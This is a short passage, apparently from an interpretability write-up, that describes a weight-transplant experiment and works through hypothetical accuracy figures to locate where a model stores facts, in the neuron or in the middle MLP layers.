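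The experimenter first copies every weight that training changed, to check that a transplant can work at all. This copy must carry over all the facts. They then copy the neuron alone, random neurons from its layer, and the neuron together with one block of later layers at a time. Suppose the model answers 3% of questions correctly with the neuron alone, 10% with the middle MLP layers alone, and 70% with both. The facts would then be mostly in the middle layers, and the model would use the neuron to access them.
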